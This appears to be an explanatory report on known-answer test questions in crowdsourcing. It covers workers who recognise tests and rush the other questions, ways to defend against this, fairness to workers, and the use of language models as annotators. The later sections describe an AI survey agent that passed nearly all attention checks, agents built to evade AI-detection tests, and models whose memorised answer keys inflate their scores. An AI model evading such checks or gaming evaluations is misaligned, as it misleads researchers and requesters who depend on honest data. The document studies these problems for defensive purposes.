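In a test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive models scored higher than the honest ones when they made up at least half of the group. With a much smaller expert, the honest models usually still scored higher, but the results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive.

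The choice of expert can therefore determine whether the scores favour correct or wrong answers, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of tasks with known answers and keeping the one that does best.

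## When contributors can tell which questions are tests

Rewarding contributors for matching known answers encourages care only on questions they think might be tests. A contributor who can recognize the tests can answer those carefully and rush through the rest.

Suppose a contributor answering yes-or-no questions is right 90 percent of the time when they answer carefully and 50 percent of the time when they don't. They recognise 80 percent of the tests and answer only those carefully. Their score on the tests is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50, or 82 percent, but their answers to the target questions are right 50 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

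More generally, let s be the share of tests that a contributor recognises, and f the share of target questions that they mistake for tests. If both kinds of question are equally hard, the score overstates accuracy on the target questions by

(s − f) × (accuracy with care − accuracy without care)

In the example, f is zero and the score is 32 points too high. If the contributor also mistook 30 percent of the target questions for tests, they would answer those carefully too, and the gap would shrink to 20 points. If the contributor could not tell tests from target questions at all, s would equal f and the gap would disappear.

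The contributor in the example has a 91 percent chance of getting at least seven of the first ten hidden tests right, compared with 17 percent for someone who guesses throughout. The logarithmic formula for weighting votes gives a score of 82 percent a weight of 1.52, which is more than the 1.39 it gives an honest contributor who is right 80 percent of the time, although coin flips should get no weight. As in the price example, adding more tests would not remove the error.

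Contributors who can recognise tests also have less incentive to be careful on the other questions. If one question in ten is a test and a contributor recognises 80 percent of the tests, only 2 of every 92 questions that look ordinary are tests. In the earlier spot-checking example, checking one answer in ten required a reward of 75 cents per match. Here, the reward would have to be about $3.45 per match on the unrecognised tests.

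### How tests give themselves away

Contributors can recognize tests by their repetition, because tests usually come up far more often than target questions. Checco and colleagues showed that colluding workers could identify the tests when a requester keeps reusing a small gold set. Tests can also stand out because they are clearer than the other questions, as attention checks nearly always do.

Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, looked at what people do when tests are easy to spot. They gave 1,000 CrowdFlower workers a survey of 34 questions, mostly about their backgrounds and earlier tasks, and included two simple attention checks. Of the 568 people who passed both, only 335 gave fully acceptable answers to the rest of the survey.

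Five experts sorted the other 233 by what was wrong with their answers. About 65 percent broke the instructions, for example by giving fewer keywords than the survey required. Just over 20 percent gave worthless answers in the right format, such as "one, two, three" as keywords for the tasks they preferred. Gadiraju and colleagues called this group, about one in twelve of the people who passed, "smart deceivers" and noted that some took care not to trip the checks. The experts had to infer people's intentions from their answers, but the checks clearly missed many poor responses.

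### An experiment with openly marked tests

Checco and colleagues ran a separate experiment on how workers behave when they know which questions are tests. Workers read a customer's review of a shoe or garment and decided whether it mentioned a size problem, a fit problem, or neither. Each page had five questions, one of them a test. When workers answered a test question wrong, the platform showed them the right answer and updated their accuracy score. Workers who scored below 40 percent on an opening quiz of five test questions could not continue.

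The experiment had three versions, each with 100 questions and five answers per question, for a total of 1,500 tasks. The 244 workers came from 46 countries, and each could take part in only one version. In the first version, the tests were unmarked. In the second, a red box marked every test, and the instructions explained what the box meant. In the third, the marking was unreliable. One third of the tests had a red box with a stated confidence of 99 percent, one third had an orange box with a stated confidence of 10 percent, and the rest had no box.

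Workers could confirm that the boxes were accurate only by getting a marked question wrong, so the researchers chose fairly hard questions as tests. In a pilot, people answered 80.4 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 89.7 percent of the others.

With reliable marking, average accuracy per page rose from 79.4 to 87.3 percent, and the median rose from four correct answers out of five to five. The time per page did not change significantly, but after the first three pages, workers who could see the marks spent a larger share of it on the tests. With unreliable marking, neither accuracy nor time per page differed measurably from the version with no marks. Checco and colleagues think this was because workers did not trust the marks. Rushing the unmarked questions was also risky, since some of them were tests.

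The paper also reports accuracy separately for tests and ordinary questions, but its charts appear to have the two labels reversed. Each page had four ordinary questions and one test, so the printed figures would give page averages of 69.1 percent without marking and 88.6 percent with it. Swapping the labels gives 78.7 and 87.3 percent, much closer to the reported averages. The table uses the swapped labels.

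| Questions | Accuracy, tests unmarked | Accuracy, tests marked |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, all pages | 65.9% | 89.0% |
| Ordinary questions, all pages | 81.9% | 86.9% |
| Tests, after the first three pages | 63.6% | 92.3% |
| Ordinary questions, after the first three pages | 76.1% | 85.6% |

The correction matters because the paper reports a dramatic and statistically significant improvement on ordinary questions after the first three pages, from 64 to 92 percent. Those figures seem to be for the test questions, and the improvement on ordinary questions was probably from 76 to 86 percent. These percentages are consistent with only 88 answers in one version and 104 in the other. With so few answers, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

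Checco and colleagues found no sign that workers neglected the ordinary questions when they could see which ones were tests. They suggest that people worked better because they no longer had to worry about invisible monitoring, but say the reasons are uncertain and the results need confirmation.

But over all pages, the marks raised accuracy by 23 points on the tests and by 5 points on the ordinary questions. A requester who looked only at the test scores would have greatly overestimated the improvement in data quality.

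### Workers who want to save effort

The experiment gave workers little reason to exploit the marks. The requester had supplied them and explained them in the instructions, so workers could easily suspect that someone was watching how they used them. Checco and colleagues recognised this problem and kept the platform's usual quality control running so that workers could see the tests were real. They left open whether people would choose to use such marks in ordinary work. People who did might care more about saving time than the average participant.

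The job was also short. The charts cover seven pages, and workers spent about three of them finding out whether the marks were reliable. Suppose a careful answer takes 12 seconds and a careless one takes 3. Someone who rushed the four ordinary questions on each of the last four pages would save less than two and a half minutes. In a job of 40 pages, each with one test question and nine ordinary ones, rushing the ordinary ones would save 54 minutes and triple the worker's hourly pay.

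The shift of time towards the tests could therefore have been the start of a larger change, or it could have gone no further. Checco and colleagues recommend following the same workers for longer. Until someone does, the experiment is better evidence that revealing the tests need not harm a short job than that requesters can rely on scores from tests that workers recognise.

### Making tests harder to recognise

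A larger gold set reduces repetition, but only a very large one removes the clue completely, because each test must come up no more often than each target question. Suppose 1,000 contributors each answer nine tests and 91 target questions, and five people answer each target question. The job has 18,200 target questions. If each test also gets five answers, the job needs 1,800 tests, all with expert answers, instead of the 50 in the earlier example.

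A requester can also replace each test after a set number of showings. If the limit is 20, the same job needs 450 tests. Contributors who join late then gain little from what earlier ones remember, and the requester can prepare new tests as the job goes on. Changing the order of a small set is much less useful, because 9,000 showings spread evenly over 50 tests still means 180 showings each. In a simulation, Checco and colleagues always served the test that contributors had seen least often, and it made no significant difference.

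*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), a study of how the quality of workers' answers changes over time, used 11,290 known-answer questions so that workers could not memorise them. Workers judged whether a short description, such as "the zebras have stripes", fitted part of a picture. Each task contained three of these questions, so one person could do more than 3,700 tasks without seeing a repeat. But the researchers had designed the questions to have obvious answers, and a large set does not prevent workers from noticing that some questions are unusually easy.

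Drawing the tests at random from the ordinary questions solves that problem. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021) did this for sources cited in Wikidata, a free online database. From the 385 references in each language, the researchers picked 45 at random and judged them by hand to use as tests. They chose 45 by estimating the most tasks one worker was likely to do. Each task had six references, two of them tests, so a worker could do 22 tasks without seeing the same test twice.

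These tests looked like the other questions because they came from the same collection, but they appeared more often. They filled a third of the places in each task but made up only 12 percent of the references, so on average a test appeared almost four times as often as an ordinary reference. Random selection also brings in doubtful cases, on which a careful worker may disagree with the key, and in this study a mismatch with the key marked a worker's contribution for rejection. The expert effort was also useful beyond testing, because the researchers added their own judgments of the 45 references to the final dataset.

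Keeping the same contributors for longer reduces repetition without any new tests. Suppose a requester with a gold set of 50 uses Figure Eight's default ten-question quiz and one test per page, and needs 36,000 target answers, or 4,000 pages:

| Contributors | Pages each | Tests shown in quizzes | Tests shown on pages | Times each test comes up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 280 |
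| 100 | 40 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 100 |

Checco and colleagues consider keeping contributors for longer the most promising defence, because better pay or task design can persuade people to stay, and experience can improve their work. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, workers became about 25 percent faster at verification tasks as they gained experience. But each of the 100 contributors sees the entire gold set by the end, so the requester needs new tests to keep them longer. Each person's mistakes also affect ten times as much of the data.

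### Comparing tests with the rest of the work

If some contributors recognise the tests anyway, a requester can look for people who do much better on tests than on target questions. The requester doesn't know the answers to the target questions, but can see how often people agree on them. An honest contributor who is right 82 percent of the time would agree with a colleague who is right 80 percent of the time on about 69 percent of yes-or-no questions. The contributor from the first example, who also scores 82 percent on the tests, would agree with that colleague on only 50 percent of the target questions. About 70 shared target questions are enough to tell the two contributors apart, with a 5 percent risk of mistaking either one for the other.

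This works only if careless answers are random. In the website job, someone who answers G to every question that does not look like a test agrees with an honest worker slightly more often than two honest workers agree with each other. Checco and colleagues also point out that colluding workers could use the same rule for the questions they do not read.

If the test questions are clearer than the target questions, everyone does better on them, including honest contributors. The requester should therefore look for contributors whose gap in accuracy between the two is unusually large compared with other people's.

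Time spent on a task is another possible signal. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) describes methods that record people's behaviour during a task and use it to predict errors and the likelihood of cheating. But in the survey by Gadiraju and colleagues, the smart deceivers took longer than the people who typed nonsense, so a minimum time would catch the second group more easily than the first. It could also penalise honest people who have become quick with practice. Checco and colleagues add that someone may spend longer on a test because they have recognised it, even if they do the rest of the work properly.

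Monitoring contributors' behaviour also affects their privacy. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, which operates the AI training platform Outlier (noyb, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*). The complaints allege third-party tracking, repeated identity checks and unanswered requests for data, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). Scale AI says that it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them. A requester who wants to time every answer also needs to justify collecting that data, although the complaints are not about comparing test scores.

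### Choosing the checks afterwards

Contributors, whether people or AI agents, cannot recognise a spot check in advance if the requester randomly chooses which answers to check after contributors submit them. This makes spot checks the most direct defence against contributors recognising tests.

The drawback of spot checks is that they require more expert work. To grade 50 answers from each of 1,000 contributors, a requester with a gold set needs 50 expert answers. A requester using spot checks needs at least 10,000 if five people answer each target question. At the National Archives study's rate of $1.10 per expert judgment, the spot checks would cost at least $11,000, compared with $55 for the gold set.

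Checking a much smaller number of answers is enough to tell whether the test scores are reliable overall. For $220, an expert could check 200 randomly chosen answers and estimate the contributors' average accuracy to within about seven percentage points. If contributors average 82 percent on the tests but 60 percent in the spot checks, the requester knows that the tests overstate accuracy. Contributors may be recognizing the tests, or the test questions may be unusually easy. The spot checks would not show which contributors were responsible for the gap.

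The requester can find those contributors by directing further checks at suspicious answers. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe a method by Hung and colleagues that chooses the next answer for an expert to check, based on how much the check would help correct the results and detect faulty workers. The requester should keep these checks separate from the random ones, because a sample of suspicious answers makes everyone look less accurate than they are.

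Spot checks also take time, so the requester has to delay payment or risk paying for bad work. *Identification of Regulatory Requirements Relevant to Business Processes* (2024) accepted that risk when it asked Mechanical Turk workers which passages of regulation were relevant to a business process. The researchers ran their quality checks only after the work was finished, paid everyone, and reposted the task when a worker had failed the checks. They also read the reasons workers gave for their answers and paid a bonus for informative ones. Honest workers didn't lose pay over a bad test question, but the researchers paid twice for some of the work.

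### Fairness to workers

When one question in ten is a test, each test answer affects how the requester judges ten answers. A careful person can therefore lose work because of one lapse or one bad question. Among the people their experts classified, Gadiraju and colleagues found that just over 6 percent had followed the instructions and given valid answers but failed an attention check. They called these people "gold standard preys".

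*A Glimpse Far into the Future* used a gentler rule. It accepted or rejected each submission based on the worker's accuracy on the last 30 tests. One miss lowered that accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points, so a single slip or an ambiguous question could not cause a rejection.

Workers often do not know how platforms judge them. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, is based on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. Half of the respondents said the standards for staying in good standing were somewhat unclear, and 36 percent said very unclear. About 31 percent had been suspended at some point, and 88 percent of those received no pay during the suspension.

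The survey covers suspensions for any reason, so it does not show how many followed failed tests. People with complaints may also have been more likely to respond. In the interviews, one Telus worker said the company rated people every week on quality-control tasks but did not train them for the more complicated ones. A former Outlier worker was suspended without pay for three months and received what looked like an automated reply from support. A manager eventually had the account restored, and the worker concluded that an automated system had flagged it for no good reason.

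For some people, such a suspension means losing their main income. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes relying on Mechanical Turk as a full-time job after a serious illness. Amazon set 30 September 2026 as the platform's closing date, but other companies still hire people for the same kinds of work.

Krista Pawloski, another Mechanical Turk worker, told researchers from the CWA union that platforms say they reveal little about suspensions to stop scammers. Her response was, "you don't punish the good people to punish the bad people".

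The platforms' argument is a good reason to hide which upcoming questions are tests, but a much weaker reason to hide the pass mark, a worker's current score or the grounds for a suspension, since none of these identifies a test in advance. In the face-labelling experiment, for example, the feedback revealed each test only after workers had submitted their answers to it.

Even when a requester reveals test questions only after workers have answered them, those workers can tell others, and the requester may have to replace the questions. But a worker who believes the answer key is wrong can't contest it without seeing the question. A platform can limit this sharing by giving all workers their score and the general reason for a decision, and showing the questions only to those who appeal.

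Checco and colleagues go further and argue that requesters should rely less on monitoring and more on long-term relationships and trust. They cite research linking electronic surveillance at work with lower trust in management. They acknowledge that if everyone could identify the tests, workers who had spent years building a good reputation might lose their advantage.

European Union law now requires some openness from platforms. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) covers work that people in the EU do through digital platforms, including online work and work by the self-employed. Platforms must explain the main factors in their automated decisions and how much each one counts. A human must make any decision to suspend an account. Platforms must give workers written reasons for a suspension or a refusal to pay, and must reply within two weeks if a worker asks for a review.

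Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law, and all but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). The directive does not require platforms to identify test questions before people answer them. It does require platforms to give workers a way to contact one another privately, and it forbids platforms to monitor those conversations. Requesters therefore can't protect a small set of known-answer questions by relying on contributors being unable to talk to one another.

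## Known answers when the contributor uses or is a language model

A correct answer to a known-answer question used to mean that a person had probably read the question, because simple automated programs usually gave wrong or meaningless answers. Language models can now read most questions and answer many of them well, so a good score no longer shows that a person did the work.

How much a contributor's use of a language model matters depends on what the requester is buying. A company that wants to know which photographs show a dog may not care whether a person or a model labels them, as long as the labels are right. But a political scientist who wants to know how people plan to vote can't use a model's answer, even if it looks sensible. Opinion questions also have no correct answers, so survey researchers rely heavily on attention checks, which a model can pass just by reading them.

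### An AI respondent that passed the checks

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an AI system that filled in surveys on its own. The system passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. When a question asked people to type the number 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, the system typed 17 every time.

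The model's score on factual questions depended on its persona. It named 95.5 percent of US state capitals correctly when playing someone with a postgraduate degree, but only 30 percent when playing someone who had not finished high school. Its overall score of 75 percent was still higher than Westwood would expect from typical people.

The experiment shows what such a system can do, but not how often anyone uses one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood's paper conflates three things: people who use a model to help with some answers, AI agents that complete a survey after someone gives them the link, and AI agents that join a survey platform and work there without human involvement. Westwood tested an agent on surveys it had been given. An agent working on a platform would also have to pass identity checks and build a believable history over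 many surveys.

Rothschild and colleagues also object that nobody can reproduce the results because Westwood withheld the code, although publishing it would have given a working tool to anyone who wanted to cheat. *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026, and the group then posted it themselves. Of the five, Andrew Gordon works for Prolific, a survey platform whose business depends on customers believing that its respondents are human, and David Rothschild used to advise the company.

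### How common AI respondents are

Gordon also led *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which tried to count AI respondents. The study recruited 5,200 people through ten platforms and flagged 11 to 16 percent of the responses from Mechanical Turk as automated, compared with 1 percent or less on every other platform. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, two of the researchers work for Prolific and a third used to advise it, while the rest are academics who said the company had not paid them.

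In a trial, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and none of the 124 completed by people. But the 125 came from only five systems, one of them Prolific's own, so the trial is weak evidence about systems built to avoid detection. Westwood declined an invitation to join the study and told Retraction Watch that outsiders cannot verify its results, because Prolific has not let them use the tool.

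The flagged responses were poor, and the researchers think most came from scripted bots. When they gave the same survey to three AI chatbots, the chatbots did better than people on nearly all the quality measures. A requester who screens respondents by quality would therefore remove the scripted bots and keep the chatbots.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, got higher figures. They tried 12 possible tests for AI on 211 people who took the survey in person and on several AI agents. Some of the tests were useless because more than 16 percent of the people failed them. They kept five that fewer than 2 percent of the people and more than 40 percent of ordinary commercial agents failed. One of the five works like a known-answer question in reverse. It asks for something that a model can do and people normally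 cannot, so a right answer counts against the respondent.

Of the people tested in person, 2.4 percent failed at least one of the five tests. On the seven online platforms, the rate ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on Mechanical Turk. The gap between Prolific and the in-person group could be due to chance. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in text or looked up an answer, which could explain part of the difference from the Prolific-funded study.

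The tests caught every agent whose designer did not know what they were. Another designer, who had full access to the tests, attempted four of the five, and that designer's agent was never caught. It cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone would use it to earn money. The cost would be less of an obstacle for someone who wanted to influence a poll. Zhang and colleagues recommend varying the tests, for much the same reason that requesters replace known-answer questions that human contributors have learned to recognise.

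Both sides of the dispute think careless people are still a bigger problem than AI agents. Westwood says in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* that rushing through surveys for the money is probably still the most common form of fraud.

### Crowd workers who use a model

People who get help from a model are harder to count than fully automated respondents. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had used crowdsourcing to collect written answers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they believed a model had written. The share was 60 percent among researchers with more than five years' experience.

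These figures reflect what researchers noticed, so they may overstate or understate how often workers used models. The most common signs were a writing style typical of AI and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Neither sign proves that a worker used a model, and a worker can avoid both by editing the text and waiting before submitting it. The respondents were also volunteers, many recruited through recent papers on crowdsourcing.

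Of the 44 researchers, 41 had expected the problem and 31 had taken precautions. The most common were warnings (21 researchers) and attention checks (19), a kind of test that Westwood's system almost always passed. Five of the ten who had expected model use but done nothing said they did not know what to do. After finding suspicious answers, 25 of the 44 excluded them and 17 rejected workers' submissions, which is a harsh response to such uncertain evidence.

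Different checks also catch different people. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a study on Prolific in which 16 participants followed an instruction invisible to people but readable by software. Only two of them had a low score on a standard bot detector. A few others passed every check but gave identical nonsensical answers.

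Known-answer questions still measure how often workers' labels are right when the workers use a language model, but several workers may use the same model and make the same mistakes. Suppose five people each answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 94 percent of the time. If three of them copy their answers from the same model, the majority always matches the model's answer, so it is right only 80 percent of the time. All five still score about 80 percent on the known-answer questions. Shared mistakes on those questions can reveal the copying, but the requester has still paid five workers for a majority answer no more accurate than the model's alone.

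### Correcting a model's totals

Many requesters now openly use a language model instead of crowd workers. They can test it on the whole gold set at once, and extra effort on the test questions should not inflate its score. But its mistakes tend to follow a pattern, so labelling more items with the same model does not average them out.

Suppose a model labels 100,000 online comments and marks 30 percent of them as toxic. The requester draws 500 comments at random and has people label them too. In this sample, the model marks 32 percent as toxic and the people mark 26 percent, so the model's figure is 6 points too high. Subtracting 6 from 30 gives a corrected figure of 24 percent.

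The corrected figure is lower than the people's 26 percent because the sample happened to contain slightly more comments of the kind the model marks as toxic, 32 percent compared with 30 percent overall. This method is called prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write it as

corrected share = model's share of all items − average of (model's label − human label) in the checked sample

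with 1 for toxic and 0 for not toxic. On average, the result equals the share that people would have found if they had labelled everything, however bad the model is. This depends on the checked sample being random. A gold set of unusually clear comments would not do, because the model probably makes fewer mistakes on those.

The model helps more when it disagrees with people on fewer individual comments. Suppose it marks 10 percent of the sample as toxic when people do not, and misses 4 percent that people mark. The margin of error for the corrected total is then 3.2 points, compared with 3.8 for the 500 human labels alone. The requester would need about 700 human labels to match that precision without the model. If the two kinds of disagreement were 18 and 12 percent, the model would still overcount by 6 points, but the corrected total would be less precise than an estimate from the human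 labels alone.

A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by using only part of the adjustment. It starts from the human figure of 26 percent and adds λ × (30 − 32), where the requester chooses λ to make the margin as small as possible. Setting λ to 1 gives the basic correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. With 10 and 4 percent disagreement, the best value is about 0.63. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that a suitable λ guarantees a result at least as precise as the human labels alone.

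A requester can also correct the model's total with its confusion matrix. People call 26 percent of the sample toxic. The model marks 22 of those 26 percentage points as toxic, a sensitivity of 84.6 percent, and wrongly marks 10 of the other 74, a false-positive rate of 13.5 percent. The correction changes the model's total from 30 percent to (30 − 13.5)/(84.6 − 13.5), or 23 percent.

| Method | Estimated toxic share | 95% margin of error |
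|---|---|---|
| Model's labels, uncorrected | 30.0% | ±0.3 points, ignoring the model's errors |
| 500 human labels alone | 26.0% | ±3.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 24.0% | ±3.2 points |
| PPI++ | 24.7% | ±2.9 points |
| Confusion matrix | 23.2% | ±4.3 points |

The uncorrected figure has by far the smallest margin of error and is probably the furthest from what people would say. Chen and colleagues proved that, with large random samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the confusion-matrix correction. However, the confusion-matrix correction does not require the checked items to match the job's mix of answers. Lee and colleagues show that it still works with a gold set that is half toxic, for example, as long as the model's error rates on toxic and harmless comments are the same in the gold set and the job. Prediction-powered inference would give the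 wrong total with such a set.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that analyses based on uncorrected model labels reported nonexistent effects 30 to 38 percent of the time, when the rate should have been 5 percent. One correction method restored the 5 percent rate with 100 human labels. But when 1,000 human labels were available, using them without the model's labels gave the best balance between false findings and missed ones.

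The requester should use separate human labels to improve the model and to measure its errors. If the requester rewrites the instructions until the model does well on the 500 checked comments, the model's error rate on those comments will be lower than its error rate on the rest. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) divides the human labels into one group for training the model and another for measuring its errors.

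### Errors that differ between groups

A correction for the overall total can be wrong for parts of the data. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared model labels with crowd labels on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5 marked as toxic 12 percent of those without "you" or a similar word, and 51 percent of those with four or more such words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6 and 10 percent. Haiku called a friendly recommendation of an article toxic when it was addressed to "you", but not when the researchers changed "you" to "they".

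People address each other more in long exchanges, so this one error created a false trend. In Haiku's labels, the share of toxic comments rose by 0.93 percentage points with each further level of replies, whereas in the crowd's labels it fell by 0.12 points.

Correcting for Haiku's overall error rates made the trend worse, raising it to 2.02 points per level. The correction assumes that the model is wrong equally often at every level, so it treats the whole trend as real and enlarges it, because random errors would have made a real trend look smaller.

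All seven language models in the study marked too many comments containing "you" as toxic, so a majority vote or a joint estimate would repeat the error, and peer prediction could reward it.

High overall agreement with people does not rule out such an error either. Yue and Vance proved that a model could score 0.9 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, and its labels could still show anything from a clear fall to a clear rise in toxicity. The solution is to correct the trend itself using the human labels. In their simulations, 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend. They chose the comments at random, gave those that affected the trend most a higher chance of selection, and then adjusted for the unequal chances.

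The same problem arises when a model judges the answers of two other models. Suppose model A is right 60 percent of the time and model B 57 percent. The judge grades 65 percent of A's answers and 75 percent of B's correctly, and is equally accurate on right and wrong answers from the same model. It therefore accepts 53 percent of A's answers and 53.5 percent of B's. If the requester measures the judge's error rates only on A's answers and uses them to correct both scores, A gets 60 percent and B gets 61.7 percent, which wrongly ranks B higher.

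Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. The judges graded two models' answers to biology questions, and were much more accurate on one model's answers than on the other's. Fiedler measured accuracy as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. One judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. When the same error rates were used for both models, the corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

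Fiedler advises researchers to report this figure separately for each model they compare, with confidence intervals, and to be cautious about any corrected result when the figure is low. The interval around a final score should also account for the uncertainty from the human-labelled sample. In the toxicity example, leaving that out would shrink the margin from about 3 points to 0.3.

### Testing whether a model can replace a person

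Corrections work for totals and trends, but some requesters need a label for every item and want to know whether a model is good enough to supply it. A fixed standard such as 80 percent agreement is hard to justify because people also disagree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares the model with individual people instead.

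At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether the model's label or that person's matches more of the others' labels. Suppose Hana, Julia and the model label a comment toxic, and Ivan labels it harmless. With Ivan set aside, the model's label matches both of the others' and Ivan's matches neither, so the model does better on this item. With Hana set aside, the model's label and Hana's each match one of the other two, so they tie.

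The researcher repeats this for every item and every person. The model gets a small allowance because its labels are much cheaper. The model beats a person if its results, with the allowance, are better than that person's by more than chance would explain. It passes if it beats at least half of the people. On nine of the ten datasets in the 2025 study, at least one model passed with some version of the instructions.

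This test needs the same people to label every item, which rarely happens in crowdsourcing. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, the model passes if the data show that it increases disagreement by less than 10 percent. If people's agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their disagreement is 0.40, so agreement with the model included has to stay above 0.56.

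Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With standard instructions, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35 percent. With the best of five ways of instructing each model, they passed in 47 percent, though choosing the best of several results overstates a model's performance. About 100 items were often enough. Results depended mainly on the task, so a model that passes on one task may fail on another.

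A model that passes can take the place of a typical person in a group, but its labels may still be unsafe for some analyses, because the test measures overall agreement, which can hide errors like the one with "you". Omar and colleagues also warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, and suggest running the test separately for each group that matters.

### Test questions in the training data

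A model may have seen the known-answer questions and their answers during training, especially if the requester took them from a public dataset. Its score on those questions can then overstate its accuracy on the target questions, as happens when a worker recognises the tests. If a model has memorised 30 percent of a gold set and is right on 80 percent of everything else, it will score 86 percent on the gold set and 80 percent on the target questions.

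Researchers can look for this by asking the model about the answer key itself. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* did so before comparing three models with the published views of a panel of surgeons. The researchers asked for details such as the panel's size and the percentage of surgeons who endorsed particular statements. No model could give the size or name the lead and senior authors of the panel's published consensus. GPT-5.2 gave confident figures for seven of the questions, but only one was right. It also gave the same figure for a statement the researchers made up, which suggests it was guessing.

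Made-up items are a useful control because they show how often a model produces a plausible answer without having seen the source. But a model that cannot reproduce an answer key may still have learned from it. It is safer to have people label a fresh random sample of the target questions and to keep the answers private. The requester needs such a sample for prediction-powered inference anyway.

### When the human labels are wrong

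All these methods compare the model with human labels, so they carry over any mistakes in those labels. In the toxicity example, if the people who checked the sample missed one toxic comment in five and made no other mistakes, the corrected total of 24 percent would be a fifth too low. The true share would be 30 percent, the same as the model's original figure, so the correction would have introduced the error.

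If 10 percent of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90 percent, while one that has memorised the key scores 100 percent. A score well above the key's accuracy is therefore reason to suspect that the model has seen the key or makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote it.

Questions on which a strong model disagrees with the answer key are a good place to look for errors in the key, but rereading only those questions biases the results in the model's favour. Each correction to a yes-or-no question can then only raise the model's score, because nobody rereads the questions that both the model and the key got wrong. The requester should also have an expert reread a random sample of the questions on which the model and the key agree, without showing the expert their shared answer.

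For some questions, the right answer depends on whom the requester asks. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026), 321 people judged how distressed the writers of 1,198 Reddit posts were. The posts came from six communities, including veterans, mothers and fathers. Raters who belonged to the community and knew where a post came from agreed with that community's overall judgment slightly more often than outsiders who did not know. The size of the difference varied between communities.

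Most of the models, which dated from 2025 or earlier, overestimated distress, though Claude Opus 4 did not do so overall. When a community judged that a post showed little or no distress, the models with downloadable weights matched that judgment only 31 to 44 percent of the time. Human outsiders overestimated distress about as often as they underestimated it, so an outsider's view alone does not explain the models' error.

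How people label the sample can also change the answer that a correction aims for. Yue and Vance found that replies to toxic comments were 2.4 times as likely to be toxic as replies to non-toxic comments when they used all the raters' votes on each comment, but only 1.6 times as likely when they used one rater's vote. On a smaller set of comments, the figure rose from 2.5 to 3.4 when raters could see the comment being answered. A requester therefore has to decide who will label the checked sample, how many people will label each item and what they will see, because the correction can only bring the model's results into line with those labels.
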